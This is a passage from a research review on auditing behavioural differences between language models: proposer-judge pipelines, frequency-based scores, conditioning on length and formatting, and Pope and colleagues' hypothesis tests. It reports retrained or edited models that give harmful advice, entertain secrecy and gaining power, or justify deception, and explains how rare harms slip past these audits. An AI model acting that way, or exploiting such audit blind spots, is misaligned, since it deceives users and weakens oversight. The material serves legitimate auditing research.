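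Dunlap and colleagues instruct the proposer to find differences on which a person could rank the two models "given any tuple of text outputs", meaning any pair of answers. A person can rank any two answers by length or formality, but can rank them by how reckless their financial advice is only if both give such advice. A proposer that followed this instruction literally would leave out every difference that appears only on certain subjects, including many differences in values or refusals.

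The same team also showed what a model suggests when it has no answers to read. They wanted a fixed list to compare with VibeCheck's findings, so they asked GPT-4o for "common ways in which two language models can differ in their outputs". It returned ten:

- assertiveness
- detail and elaboration
- formality
- emotional tone
- creativity and originality
- explicitness
- humour and playfulness
- engagement
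- logical rigour
- conciseness

Most of these describe how an answer is written. Logical rigour and creativity have more to do with content, but assertiveness, which GPT-4o defined as confident instead of tentative language, is about how little an answer hedges. Nothing on the list concerns what a model refuses, recommends or values. But the request was for differences that a person could easily interpret and rank, which invites answers about style.

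Dunlap and colleagues had judges score real conversations on the ten qualities in the list, comparing Llama 3 with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A simple classifier given only these scores identified the right model 72.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. One round of VibeCheck, whose proposer had read the answers, reached 68.7%, and three rounds reached 80.3%. Stock remarks about style, written without seeing the answers and then checked by a judge, are enough to tell many models apart. A judge's confirmation of such a remark therefore doesn't show that the proposer read the answers carefully. An auditor can make the same request without supplying the answers and see how much of a report it reproduces.

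Reading the answers did add a difference that the blind list didn't cover. One of VibeCheck's ten main findings for these models was that Llama commented less on ethics. Most of the others concerned features such as tone, humour, bold type and formatting.

### Grouping the remarks

In Kempf and colleagues' comparison, the proposer could have mentioned harmful advice in about 34 pairs and length in about 800. Their clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, sets isolated remarks aside as noise.

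Remarks about length resemble each other whatever the prompt was, but remarks about harmful advice may not, since one may concern a loan, another a diet and another a quarrel with an employer. If the algorithm places these far apart, it can discard them all, even though a person would see at once that they belong together. On the retrained Qwen, the algorithm grouped enough of them to produce a hypothesis. It might miss a rarer or more varied harm, though this is a conjecture and depends on how small a cluster the auditor allows.

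The rule that 65% of a cluster's remarks must name the same model is also more likely to discard real differences when clusters are small. Suppose one model really accounts for 75% of the remarks of a given kind. Its share of a cluster of 400 remarks will almost certainly exceed 65%, but its share of a cluster of 12 will fall short about 16% of the time, if the remarks are independent. The rule did not discard the harmful advice, because those remarks consistently named the retrained model.

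A difference whose direction depends on the subject can be missed even before the grouping. Xu and colleagues tested this with bills from before and after 2011, planting five differences in subject matter that ran in one direction in the earlier period and the opposite direction in the later one. GPT-4.1 scored 0.27 when it read a mixture of both periods and 0.79 when it received examples of each difference separately. The same problem would arise if one model refused more often than the other on some subjects and less often on others.

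Dunlap and colleagues reduce their list by asking GPT-4o to merge similar findings and keep the most frequent ones. They also ask it to look for pairs of qualities where nearly every answer high on one is also high on the other. If a model's reckless advice always comes in short answers, the finding about recklessness could be lost at this step. The instructions elsewhere tell GPT-4o to prefer the more informative or specific of two similar findings, which might save the finding about recklessness, but GPT-4o has to choose without going back to the answers.

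### How the score treats a rare behaviour

Suppose the harmful advice has survived all this and reached the judge. Let $c$ be the share of all pairs in which a hypothesis points to the right model, and $w$ the share in which it points to the wrong one. With frequency $f$ and accuracy $a$, these are $c = fa$ and $w = f(1-a)$, which is where the formula for the frequency difference comes from:

$$c - w = fa - f(1-a) = f(2a-1).$$

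On the retrained Qwen it came to 0.73 for shorter answers and 0.034 for harmful advice.

Since $2a-1$ is never more than 1, the frequency difference can't exceed the frequency. The hypothesis about harmful advice already has perfect accuracy, so a better judge or clearer wording of the same finding couldn't raise its frequency difference above 0.034. The hypothesis about shorter answers would still rank higher even if its accuracy were only 53%.

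In practice, sorting hypotheses by frequency difference gives nearly the same order as sorting them by frequency. Kempf and colleagues found that the accuracy of hypotheses about their two model organisms was mostly between 80% and 100%, so $2a-1$ was mostly between 0.6 and 1, while the frequencies were spread over nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%.

Other procedures use scores that look different but behave the same way. Dunlap and colleagues average verdicts of 1, 0 and −1, which gives the frequency difference again, and discard anything below 0.05. That threshold would remove harmful advice, at 0.034, but keep a difference in tone that applied to every pair with an accuracy of only 53%.

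Zhong and colleagues' checking model gives a hypothesis 1 point if it picks the right text, 0 if it picks the wrong one and half a point if it cannot decide. The average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c - w),$$

which comes to 0.517 for the harmful advice. A meaningless hypothesis scores about 0.5. Because the system estimates the score from only 400 pairs, a hypothesis that applied to every pair and was right half the time would have a standard error of 0.025. It would beat 0.517 by luck about one time in four. With sixty candidates competing for five places, the harmful advice would have very little chance.

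A test of statistical significance may also miss harmful advice that appears in only a few answers. Pope and colleagues measure how well a hypothesis separates two models by the chance that a random answer from one scores higher than a random one from the other, with ties counting half. If the judge gave every harmless answer the same score, harmful advice in 3.4% of one model's answers would again produce 0.517. In their comparisons of real models, the weakest hypotheses to pass the test averaged between 0.57 and 0.62. A hypothesis about the harmful advice would probably fail unless the advice was concentrated in one group of prompts, such as those about money.

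Xu and colleagues' experiment supports this arithmetic, because it also tested a method that avoids small samples. The method measured the features of all the bills with an SAE, selected the three that best told the groups apart using a standard statistical technique, and then had GPT-4.1 describe them. Its score for the social-policy differences still fell from 0.39 with an even split to 0.23 at the 20% setting, the same score as for arbitrarily divided bills. Selecting the features that best separate two groups can therefore miss a rare difference even when the method measures all the data.

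Each of these scores is reasonable for its intended purpose. Someone choosing a chatbot for daily use should care more about a habit that affects four answers out of five than about one that affects one in thirty. For an auditor, the rarer habit may matter more, but a score based on frequency can't reflect that.

### Whether proposers prefer style

Frequency explains much of why proposers report differences of style first. It is less clear whether they also favour style over substance when the two are equally frequent.

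Pope and colleagues' results suggest that any such preference is weak enough for common substantive differences to overcome. When they planted a persona, an average of 65% of the prompt groups on other subjects produced a hypothesis that identified it, and most of the remaining hypotheses described related but vaguer traits. They also compared a Llama model with a version retrained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. One theme that emerged was step-by-step analysis, which is partly a matter of style. Another was that the retrained model's responses supported human supervision, while the original's entertained secrecy and gaining power.

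The prompts that revealed the difference over supervision were well suited to finding differences of substance. They came from a collection of statements about beliefs and behaviour, such as a willingness to defer to experts, and a model can hardly respond to those without taking a position. It has far fewer occasions to take one when asked for recipes or computer code.

Dunlap and colleagues found some evidence on the other side when they ran VibeCheck on answers written by people and by ChatGPT, which 200 human annotators had already compared. Three of VibeCheck's ten findings were versions of the same point, that ChatGPT's answers were longer and more thorough. The annotators had noticed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts, but VibeCheck missed this. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to using GPT-4o as the proposer, because a GPT model may share the weakness it is supposed to detect.

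At least two other explanations are possible: invented facts may have been too rare in the sample, and they are harder to detect than differences of style. An answer's length is visible in the text, but detecting an invented fact requires knowledge of the true one. Kempf and colleagues' proposer, a later model, did report invented facts in both retrained models, where they were fairly common. This suggests that knowledge and frequency matter as much as a bias toward style. If lack of knowledge is the obstacle, letting the proposer look facts up would help more than telling it to ignore style.

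To isolate a built-in preference for style, a researcher would have to plant a stylistic and a substantive difference that are equally frequent and equally easy to see. One hidden instruction might add a heading to the answers to a tenth of the prompts, and another might recommend the riskier of two options on a different tenth. The researcher would then count how often the proposer mentioned each difference and which it put first. Kempf, Pope, Dunlap and their colleagues did not match differences this way, so the preference remains a plausible conjecture. Even if it exists, an instruction to ignore style would change only which differences the proposer mentions. A batch of 20 pairs would still contain an average of 0.68 cases of harmful advice, and the finding would still score 0.034.

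## Measuring the known stylistic differences and conditioning on them

An auditor can find many stylistic differences with a short program before any proposer reads an answer. The auditor can then hold those differences constant, which statisticians call conditioning, so that they don't crowd out other differences. To do this, the auditor compares only answers that are alike in some measured property, such as length, or removes that property's effect by calculation.

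### Counting style with plain code

For each answer, the program counts tokens, sentences, headings, list items, bold passages, tables and hedging words. Most of these counts need only a line of pattern matching, because chatbots format their answers in Markdown notation, where one to six hash signs start a heading and double asterisks surround bold text. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) includes patterns for headings, lists, bold, code blocks and emoji.

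Such counts help distinguish a change in style from a change in content. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods for making a model's answers more original. The unmodified model's answers averaged 261 tokens, and 43% of them contained a list. One method cut the average to 23 tokens and removed nearly all formatting. Another, DARLING, raised the average to 410 tokens and the share with lists to 86%. The researchers also compared the frequency of function words such as "the" and "of", which reveal little about the subject but vary from writer to writer. DARLING shifted these frequencies about three times as much as the researchers' own method did, and they concluded that much of its apparent originality was a change in style.

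Hedging words should be counted per 100 tokens as well as per answer because, as *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) notes, a longer answer has more room for any pattern to appear. In one set of paired answers in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the preferred answers contained 6.05 hedging words on average and the rejected ones 4.43, but the preferred answers were also longer, at 138.5 tokens against 107.2. Per 100 tokens the figures are 4.4 and 4.1, so length accounts for most of the apparent difference in caution.

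A limit on answer length can also distort the counts. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, retrained a Qwen model to give short, plain answers in Korean and compared it with the original. About three quarters of the original model's answers hit the initial limit of 700 tokens. With a much higher limit, the original's median answer was 737 tokens long, compared with 77 for the retrained model. Cutting an answer off also removes its ending, where warnings often appear. The auditor should therefore set the limit high and count how many answers still reach it.

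### Making the answers alike

The auditor can ask both models for the same format. Sun and colleagues tried this with four open models. In one test, they added an instruction to every prompt asking for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and in another, they asked for plain text without bold, lists or markup. The models generally complied. A classifier trained on the new answers still identified the right model 93.0% of the time under the length instruction and 91.4% under the plain-text one, compared with 96.3% with neither instruction. The models' answers therefore still differ considerably after such an instruction, although the classifier can't show how much of the difference is substance.

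This approach requires new answers, and it changes what the models say. A 100-word limit, for example, leaves little room for caveats. The models may also interpret the same instruction differently. When Han asked for about 800 characters, the original model wrote a median of 1,062 and one of the retrained versions wrote a median of 620. Some instructions have no effect. Telling a model not to write in Chinese left the rate of stray foreign text unchanged. The auditor therefore has to repeat the counts on the new answers before assuming that the styles match.

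Stripping the markup is much easier, since a program can delete hash signs, asterisks and table borders from existing answers. It is also the least effective method, because it leaves the words and the length unchanged. Sun and colleagues found that their classifier did almost as well after they had shuffled the words of every answer, so word choice alone can often identify a model. Stripping can also destroy evidence. The retrained Gemma sometimes returned raw text when the prompt explicitly asked for formatting, and after stripping, nobody could see that it had ignored the request.

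Matching keeps the answers intact and discards pairs whose lengths differ too much. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) used it to study what models lose through safety training in different languages. A judge compared answers from models with and without the training, and longer answers might have looked more informative to it. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on only the pairs with a length ratio between 0.67 and 1.5, about 66% of the total. The disparity between languages shrank by roughly 30% but did not disappear, so length accounted for at most part of it.

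Matching removed a third of the data in that study, and a loss that size makes a rare behaviour harder to detect. If 34 of 1,000 pairs contain harmful advice, a random 660 would contain about 22. Matched pairs also aren't a random selection. They probably come mostly from prompts that leave little choice of length, such as a request for a single fact, and those may not be the prompts where the models recommend different things.

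The auditor can also have another language model rewrite every answer in one style, and can later use the same technique to test a finished finding. When Sun and colleagues had a model rephrase or translate the answers, their classifier still exceeded 90% accuracy. Rewriting takes one more model call per answer. The greater risk is that the rewriting model, which has to separate style from substance, may change both. It may delete "probably" as padding when the hedge mattered, or tone down reckless advice because its training discourages such advice. Someone should read a sample of answers in both versions before any are given to the proposer.

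Han's figures are strong evidence against the seemingly easy alternative of cutting the longer answers to the length of the shorter ones. Han shortened 519 long answers by keeping only their opening sentences. The share containing a hedge fell from 51.5% to 23.5%, and the share containing a clarifying question to the user fell from 33.7% to 8.7%. Answers tend to state a position first and qualify it later, so cutting them makes a careful model look overconfident.

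### Choosing differences within groups

Statistical adjustment changes how the procedure selects differences, without changing the answers. Xu and colleagues developed two methods of this kind and tested them in the experiments with bills from the US Congress. Both build on the standard SAE method from those experiments. The strength of feature $m$ in text $i$ is $z_{i,m}$, and $Z$ is the table of all these values. The label $y_i$ is 0 or 1, depending on which group text $i$ belongs to. In a comparison of models, each text would be an answer and $y_i$ would record which model wrote it.

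The standard method uses the lasso, a form of regression that predicts $y$ from all the features at once but charges a price for every feature it uses:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \ell(y, Z\beta) + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert_1.$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction error, $\lVert\beta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on that sum. The penalty makes most coefficients exactly zero, and the method keeps the features with the largest remaining coefficients. If one model writes much shorter answers, features typical of short answers will probably rank highest.

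The researcher first names the property to condition on, which Xu and colleagues call a covariate. It might be the subject of a text or, for an auditor, the length bin that an answer falls into. The column $C_p$ is 1 for texts with property $p$ and 0 for the rest.

One method, interaction-lasso, gives the regression extra copies of the features that are active only in texts with a given property:

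$$\eta = Z\beta + C\delta + \sum_p (Z \odot C_p)\,\gamma_p.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each row of $Z$ is multiplied by that text's value of $C_p$, which sets the copy to zero wherever the property is absent. The coefficients $\delta$ absorb the effect of the properties themselves, and the method never reports them as findings. It ranks each feature by its largest coefficient in absolute value, whether general ($\beta$) or specific to a property ($\gamma_p$). A feature can therefore rank highly because it separates the models only among long answers, or because it indicates one model in long answers and the other in short ones. The copies make the table much larger and fill it mostly with zeros, which makes the estimates unstable when a property is rare.

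The other method subtracts group averages. Let $g_i$ be the group to which text $i$ belongs, such as its length bin. Then

$$\tilde z_{i,m} = z_{i,m} - \bar z_m^{(g_i)}, \qquad \tilde y_i = y_i - \bar y^{(g_i)},$$

where a bar marks the average within the group. The lasso then runs on these new values, which contain only the differences between texts in the same group. Finally, each text receives a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, so that a small group counts as much as a large one. This method assumes that a difference runs in the same direction in every group.

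### An example with two length bins

Suppose Models A and B each answer 500 prompts, and the auditor sorts the 1,000 answers into a short bin and a long bin. The short bin holds 40 answers from A and 160 from B. The long bin holds 460 from A and 340 from B. Three features differ between the models:

- Headings are missing from 90% of short answers and 10% of long ones, whichever model wrote them.
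- Model B ends 15% of its long answers with a summary. No other answers have one.
- In short answers, A recommends the riskier of two options 5% of the time and B 35%. In long answers, both do so 10% of the time.

| Feature | Model A | Model B | Overall gap (points) | Gap in short bin | Gap in long bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No headings | 16.4% | 35.6% | 19.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Closing summary | 0% | 10.2% | 10.2 | 0 | 15 |
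| Riskier option | 9.6% | 18.0% | 8.4 | 30 | 0 |

Missing headings show the largest overall gap between the two models, and risky advice shows the smallest. But the gap in headings only reflects that B writes more short answers. Within each length bin, the two models omit headings equally often.

To see what subtracting the averages does, multiply $\tilde z$ by $\tilde y$ for each answer and add up the products within a bin. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ answers from the two models, the sum is

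$$\sum_{i \in g} \tilde z_i \tilde y_i = \frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,(\bar z_B - \bar z_A).$$

For missing headings, this is zero in both bins. For closing summaries, the long bin gives (460 × 340 / 800) × 0.15, or about 29.3. For the riskier option, the short bin gives (40 × 160 / 200) × 0.30 = 9.6, which is lower than the figure for closing summaries because the short bin is small. The short bin is a quarter of the size of the long one, so reweighting counts each of its answers four times, which raises the figure for the riskier option to 38.4. The lasso considers all the features together, so its coefficients would not equal these sums, but it is more likely to select a feature with a larger sum.

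The closing summaries are also a matter of style, but they remain in the list because the auditor conditioned only on length. Conditioning on them too would remove them, though each added property splits the answers into smaller groups. For example, two length bins, with or without headings and with or without bold, already make eight groups.

### How well the methods recovered planted differences

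In the experiment with an uneven mix of bills, Xu and colleagues also gave their methods information on which of the three social-policy subjects, if any, each bill dealt with. This information did not reveal the planted difference within a subject. Besides the score for picking out the right bills, they had GPT-4.1 compare each description with the true one and award 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. The table gives this similarity score, averaged over ten runs.

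| Method | Social-policy share 50% | 35% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading a sample | 0.323 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| The same, told each bill's subject | 0.330 | 0.137 | 0.057 |
| Ordinary lasso | 0.557 | 0.383 | 0.393 |
| Lasso with interactions | 0.407 | 0.363 | 0.357 |
| Lasso after subtracting averages | 0.530 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| The same, with reweighting | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
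| Examples taken from exactly the right bills | 0.750 | 0.737 | 0.723 |

At the strongest imbalance, the reweighted method scored 0.730, about the same as a language model with ideal examples. Ordinary lasso scored 0.393, little better than the 0.347 for descriptions of arbitrarily divided bills. Most of the improvement came from the reweighting, since subtracting averages alone reached only 0.517. On the stricter test of picking out the same bills, the reweighted method scored 0.534 and ordinary lasso scored 0.230.

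The language model given each bill's subject did no better than the one without it, even though it was told to look for patterns within each subject as well as overall. Larger samples did not consistently help, and neither did a newer model, GPT-5.4. An auditor who only labels each answer "short" or "long" and asks the proposer to take this into account should therefore expect little improvement.

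The ranking changed when the planted differences ran in opposite directions before and after 2011. The lasso with interactions scored 0.600, ordinary lasso 0.484, and subtracting averages with reweighting 0.448. No method is best in both situations, and an auditor seldom knows in advance which situation applies. The auditor can calculate each candidate difference separately in every bin to see whether it changes direction.

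Xu and colleagues also tried the reweighted method on real texts with no planted differences. In speeches from Congress, they looked for differences between Republicans and Democrats, conditioning on whether a speech discussed policy or only procedure. In transcripts of mathematics lessons, they looked for what distinguishes teachers who deal well with pupils' mistakes, conditioning on how well the teachers managed behaviour. Two specialists in each field rated the findings for helpfulness from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. Findings produced only by the reweighted method averaged 3.10, against 2.50 for those produced only by ordinary lasso.

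The lessons closely resemble an auditor's problem. One finding from ordinary lasso was that some teachers have pupils collect materials and follow routines, while one from the reweighted method was that some have pupils explain concepts to one another. But the ratings rest on only five findings per method. The two methods' lists of ten also shared seven findings on the lessons and eight on the speeches, so conditioning changed only two or three findings in ten, a modest correction on real data. Requests for procedural permission appeared in both lists for the speeches.

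All these texts were bills, speeches and lessons, and nobody has yet shown that the methods work as well on the outputs of language models. The bills were also favourable material because both groups always had some on every social-policy subject. Even at the strongest imbalance, each subject had 80 bills in one group and 320 in the other.

### When the models' lengths hardly overlap

With two language models, the auditor may have much less to compare. In Kempf and colleagues' test, the retrained Qwen averaged 68 tokens and the original averaged 496. An auditor who accepted only length ratios up to 1.5 would find very few pairs, if any.

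Length bins have the same problem. In the formula for the sum within a bin, the gap is multiplied by $n_A n_B/(n_A+n_B)$. If one model has no answers in the bin, this factor is zero, and no weight can raise it. A bin with 1 answer from A and 99 from B has a factor of 0.99, compared with 25 for an even split of 100. The result in the uneven bin depends on A's single answer, and giving the bin more weight would amplify that noise.

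Conditioning on length can hide the harmful advice along with the difference in length. If Qwen's harmful advice comes in answers of 60 or 70 tokens and the original model almost never writes answers that short, there is almost nothing to compare them with. The report could then be empty, and look reassuring, despite the harmful advice. Before conditioning, the auditor should count each model's answers in every length bin, and afterwards state what share of the answers fell in bins that both models used. If the share is small, the remaining option is to ask both models for answers of the same length and compare those.

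### When the style carries the substance

Conditioning makes most sense for something settled before the model writes anything, such as the subject of the prompt. Length is different because the model produces it together with the content. Suppose retraining makes a model careless, and part of that carelessness is writing less and leaving out warnings. Comparing only answers of equal length would then remove part of the change the auditor wants to find, which statisticians call over-adjustment.

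Han asked the models about investments and used software to check their answers for warnings that Korean industry rules call for, such as the warning that investors may lose their capital. The original model gave 27.6% of the required warnings, and the retrained short-answer model gave only 6.1%. This difference is substantive because a customer who doesn't know the risk could lose money. When Han adjusted for length in a regression, the sign of the difference flipped, making the short-answer model appear more forthcoming. Han discarded this result because length was itself a product of the retraining.

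Han instead asked both models for answers of about 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. The gap of about 22 points fell to between 3 and 5 points at the two longer lengths and was indistinguishable from zero at the two shorter ones. Asking the original model to be brief therefore reproduced most of the loss of warnings, although this doesn't prove that brevity caused the loss in the retrained model. Han's records also don't show for certain which model produced each answer about investments, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

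Han trained another version of the model on answers that included the warnings, and it gave them 60 to 82 points more often than the original at every requested length. Conditioning on length would preserve this improvement but nearly erase the short-answer model's omission, even though that model's customers still don't get the warning. If a gap shrinks at equal length, length may explain it, and the auditor should report the gap with that explanation instead of deleting it.

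### Separating length from hedging

Han tried to separate length from hedging under far more controlled conditions than an auditor has, and did not succeed. An auditor may therefore not be able to condition on length alone and leave hedging free to vary, which might otherwise be better because hedging can be substantive.

The test used questions from KoBBQ, a Korean collection about social stereotypes. In the ambiguous questions, the text does not contain the answer, so the model should reply that it is unknown. The original model chose a definite answer 18.6% of the time. Han retrained it three times on each of four kinds of answer to the same 519 prompts and measured how this rate changed.

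| Answers used in training | Average change (points) | Spread between the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Long, as first written | −1.53 | 0.21 |
| The long answers, cut short | −0.49 | 0.86 |
| Short, rewritten in a plain style | +0.82 | 0.88 |
| Short, but keeping hedges and questions | −0.48 | 4.23 |

Training on short, rewritten answers made the model commit itself slightly more often, while training on the long originals made it commit itself less. Training on the originals shortened by cutting had an effect in between. If length were the whole explanation, it would have had the same effect as training on the rewritten answers. But cutting also removed about half of the hedges, so the result could reflect length, hedging, or something else about the rewriting. Models trained on the cut answers still wrote about 1,300 characters at a time, so they had not learned to be brief.

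Han then built the missing combination, short answers that kept their hedges and questions. The three runs gave changes of −0.64, +1.71 and −2.52 points, too scattered to support any conclusion. These answers also ended on a question more often than the others, which introduced another difference.

An auditor who has only finished answers can't cleanly separate style from substance. Adjusting for length will also remove some of the difference in hedging, and adjusting for hedging words will remove some real differences in caution. Hedging words are worth counting, but it is safer not to condition on them until someone has read what the hedges are about.

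### A precedent in chatbot rankings

Public rankings of chatbots have faced the same problem for longer. On sites called arenas, users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. Because users may favor bold text and long answers, the arena LMArena began adjusting for style in 2024. Zilinskas and colleagues applied a similar adjustment to Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, using 137,293 votes on 116 models.

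Their formula gives the probability that Model A wins a vote:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Each $\beta$ is a model's rating, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two answers in a stylistic feature such as bold text, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The ratings then reflect users' preferences after controlling for the measured stylistic differences.

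Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. But the features overlapped so much that Zilinskas and colleagues could not determine how much each one contributed. A typical difference in headings was associated with 22.3% better odds of winning when considered alone, but only 9.1% better odds when they also accounted for bold, lists, emoji and code blocks.

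They then checked whether the adjusted ranking was a better guide to ability. For 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, the original ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the index. The correlation was 0.703 for the ranking adjusted for formatting and 0.635 for the fully adjusted one. These differences are within the margin of error, so they don't show that adjustment made the ranking worse, but there is no sign that it helped. The votes can't show whether formatting sways voters whatever the content, or whether better models also organise their answers better. In the second case, the adjustment removes some real quality.

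Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the original and adjusted rankings side by side. An auditor can likewise run the comparison with and without conditioning and keep both lists of findings. If a difference appears only after conditioning, style probably crowded it out. If a difference disappears, the auditor should read some of the answers behind it before dismissing it, because conditioning would also have removed the finding about missing investment warnings.

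## Asking for differences beyond a baseline description

Conditioning changes the answers or the calculation. An auditor can also write the known differences as a baseline description, such as "Model B gives shorter answers with fewer headings", and have the proposer look for others. Weaker versions of this method change only the request to the proposer, while stronger ones also change which answers it receives.

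### An instruction to prefer content

The simplest method is to add a sentence to the proposer's instructions. Pope and colleagues ask their proposer, OpenAI's GPT-5, to focus on content and meaning "more than stylistic or formatting differences". They also tell it to refer to specific details in the answers and use no more than 100 words.

They did not run the comparison without this sentence, so its benefit is unmeasured. The benefit may well be small, since Xu and colleagues' proposer did no better when told each bill's subject. But the instruction is easy to add, and "more than" still allows findings that mix style and substance, such as the retrained Gemma's missing medical disclaimers.

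### A running list of covered themes

Pope and colleagues also tell the proposer what it has already found. Once ten hypotheses have passed a provisional statistical test, software groups them by meaning into at most five clusters and picks the most central hypothesis from each. A language model summarises these in a short list of themes, and every later request includes the list with an instruction to focus on different features. They update the list each time ten more hypotheses pass.

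The list is meant to keep out differences that appear almost everywhere. For example, a model retrained on written reasoning answers more abstractly on nearly every subject, so without the list, many groups of prompts could produce the same finding.

However, the list covers substance as well as style. If an early hypothesis concerns deception, the list may steer the proposer away from deception even if a later group of prompts reveals a worse case. An auditor can avoid this by keeping only stylistic themes on the list. The list also goes unused if fewer than ten hypotheses pass, which is likely when two models differ only slightly.

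Pope and colleagues tested this step by switching it off. Their measure of how well a hypothesis separates two models is called AUC, short for "area under the curve". The judge's score is higher the better an answer fits the description of the original model. If $s_1$ is the score of a random answer from that model and $s_2$ that of a random answer from the altered one, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_1 > s_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_2).$$

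Suppose three answers from the original model score 80, 60 and 40, and three from the altered model score 50, 40 and 20. Of the nine pairings, the original model's answer scores higher in seven, ties in one and scores lower in one. Counting the tie as half, the AUC is 7.5/9, or about 0.83. A useless hypothesis has an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

The table gives the results for two altered models, one retrained on written reasoning and one with ten edited facts. The average AUC includes hypotheses that failed the test. The last column measures how little the hypotheses overlap in wording.

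| Altered model | Running list | Passed, of 135 | Average AUC | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on reasoning | On | 117 | 0.702 | 0.898 |
| Retrained on reasoning | Off | 124 | 0.755 | 0.874 |
| Ten edited facts | On | 9 | 0.521 | 0.907 |
| Ten edited facts | Off | 18 | 0.538 | 0.899 |

With the list enabled, fewer hypotheses passed and they separated the models less well, but their wording varied slightly more. The pattern was the same when the proposer received ten or thirty answers per model instead of twenty. Pope and colleagues accept this trade-off to get broader coverage.

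However, descriptions can differ in wording without differing in substance. "Uses exclamation marks" and "adopts an upbeat tone" share no words, but both describe style. The test therefore doesn't show whether the list brings out more differences in values, refusals or advice.

### Results on three altered models

Pope and colleagues used both the instruction and the running list in three case studies. The first was the Llama model retrained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The second was another Llama model in which they had changed ten facts using ROME, which edits a model's weights directly. One edit made Tirana, Albania, the city where Abel Seyler was living when he died. The third was a Llama model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter.

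The prompts came from three sets: Persona (statements about beliefs and behaviour), BOLD (unfinished sentences from Wikipedia), and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The figures below are averages over three runs, and the AUCs cover only the hypotheses that passed.

| Altered model | Prompts | Proposed | Passed | AUC on similar prompts | AUC on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
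| Retrained on reasoning | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.740 | 0.686 |
| Retrained on reasoning | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.703 | 0.636 |
| Retrained on reasoning | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| Ten edited facts | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| Ten edited facts | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
| Ten edited facts | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 | 0.681 |
| Trained to forget | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – |
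| Trained to forget | BOLD | 50 | 10 | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| Trained to forget | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.7 | 0.578 | 0.536 |

The number of hypotheses that pass depends partly on how many answers the judge scores. With $N$ answers, half from each model, the AUC of a useless hypothesis varies by chance with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{3N}$. The judge scored 120 answers per hypothesis for the reasoning model and 400 for the forgetful model, so the standard errors are 0.053 and 0.029. The third comparison could therefore detect weaker differences than the first, which makes its zero on Persona more convincing.

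The edits had several side effects. The edited model often turned open questions into quizzes or rating scales, and it brought up Albanian, Belarusian and Soviet politics when discussing unrelated subjects, probably because of edits like the one about Tirana. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional yes-or-no test barely detected these changes, with an average change of about 1.5 percentage points on the Persona statements.

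The forgetful model left more blanks in the BOLD sentences and gave vaguer or less accurate answers. None of the hypotheses about these sentences mentioned Harry Potter, so the procedure found a side effect outside the subject of the training.

These results show that a comparison with both corrections can find substantive differences, but much of the report on the edited model is still about format. Its summary of side effects cites 40 hypotheses for the model's habit of writing quizzes and rating scales, and only 8 for its greater readiness to justify harm or deception. An auditor who ranked the side effects by number of supporting hypotheses would put the quizzes first. The quizzes are a real change that users would notice, and the imbalance might have been worse without the instruction.

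### Hypotheses that bundle style with substance

A hypothesis passes Pope and colleagues' test if it helps the judge tell the models apart, and one that mentions several differences gives the judge more information. They observe that the test therefore favours long hypotheses that combine tone, style, stance and content. In one such hypothesis, which had an AUC of 0.919, the original Llama model tells anecdotes, contradicts itself and sometimes endorses deception, while the retrained model reasons step by step and states its limits as an AI.

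The score doesn't show which difference the judge relied on, as with the SAE method's mixed hypotheses about the retrained Qwen. A hypothesis about that model's harmful advice alone might have an AUC of only 0.517. Adding "and gives much shorter answers" would raise the AUC considerably, and the combined hypothesis could pass even if the part about harmful advice were false. Pope and colleagues warn that a hypothesis can pass without every clause being accurate.

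They also shortened six hypotheses about the reasoning model by hand and tested them again. The average AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.75, although the AUC rose for two of the six. The extra details therefore seem to help the judge, but not much.

They address bundling with a thematic summary. GPT-5 reads all the hypotheses that passed, sorts the recurring differences into themes and cites the hypotheses behind each one. For the reasoning model, the summary put step-by-step analysis, honesty and attitudes to human supervision under separate headings, so an auditor can find the passage on supervision without reading remarks about anecdotes.

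But Pope and colleagues leave testing the themes themselves to future work. A theme may rest on a clause in a hypothesis that contributed nothing to that hypothesis's score. Before relying on an important theme, the auditor should rewrite it as a hypothesis about one difference and give it to the judge.

### Showing the proposer what the list fails to explain

Dunlap and colleagues change both the answers they show the proposer and what they ask it to find. After VibeCheck's first round, judges score every pair of answers on each quality found so far, such as formality. A simple classifier then uses these scores to predict which model wrote which answer. The proposer receives the pairs that the classifier got wrong, along with the current list of qualities, and looks for differences the list doesn't cover.

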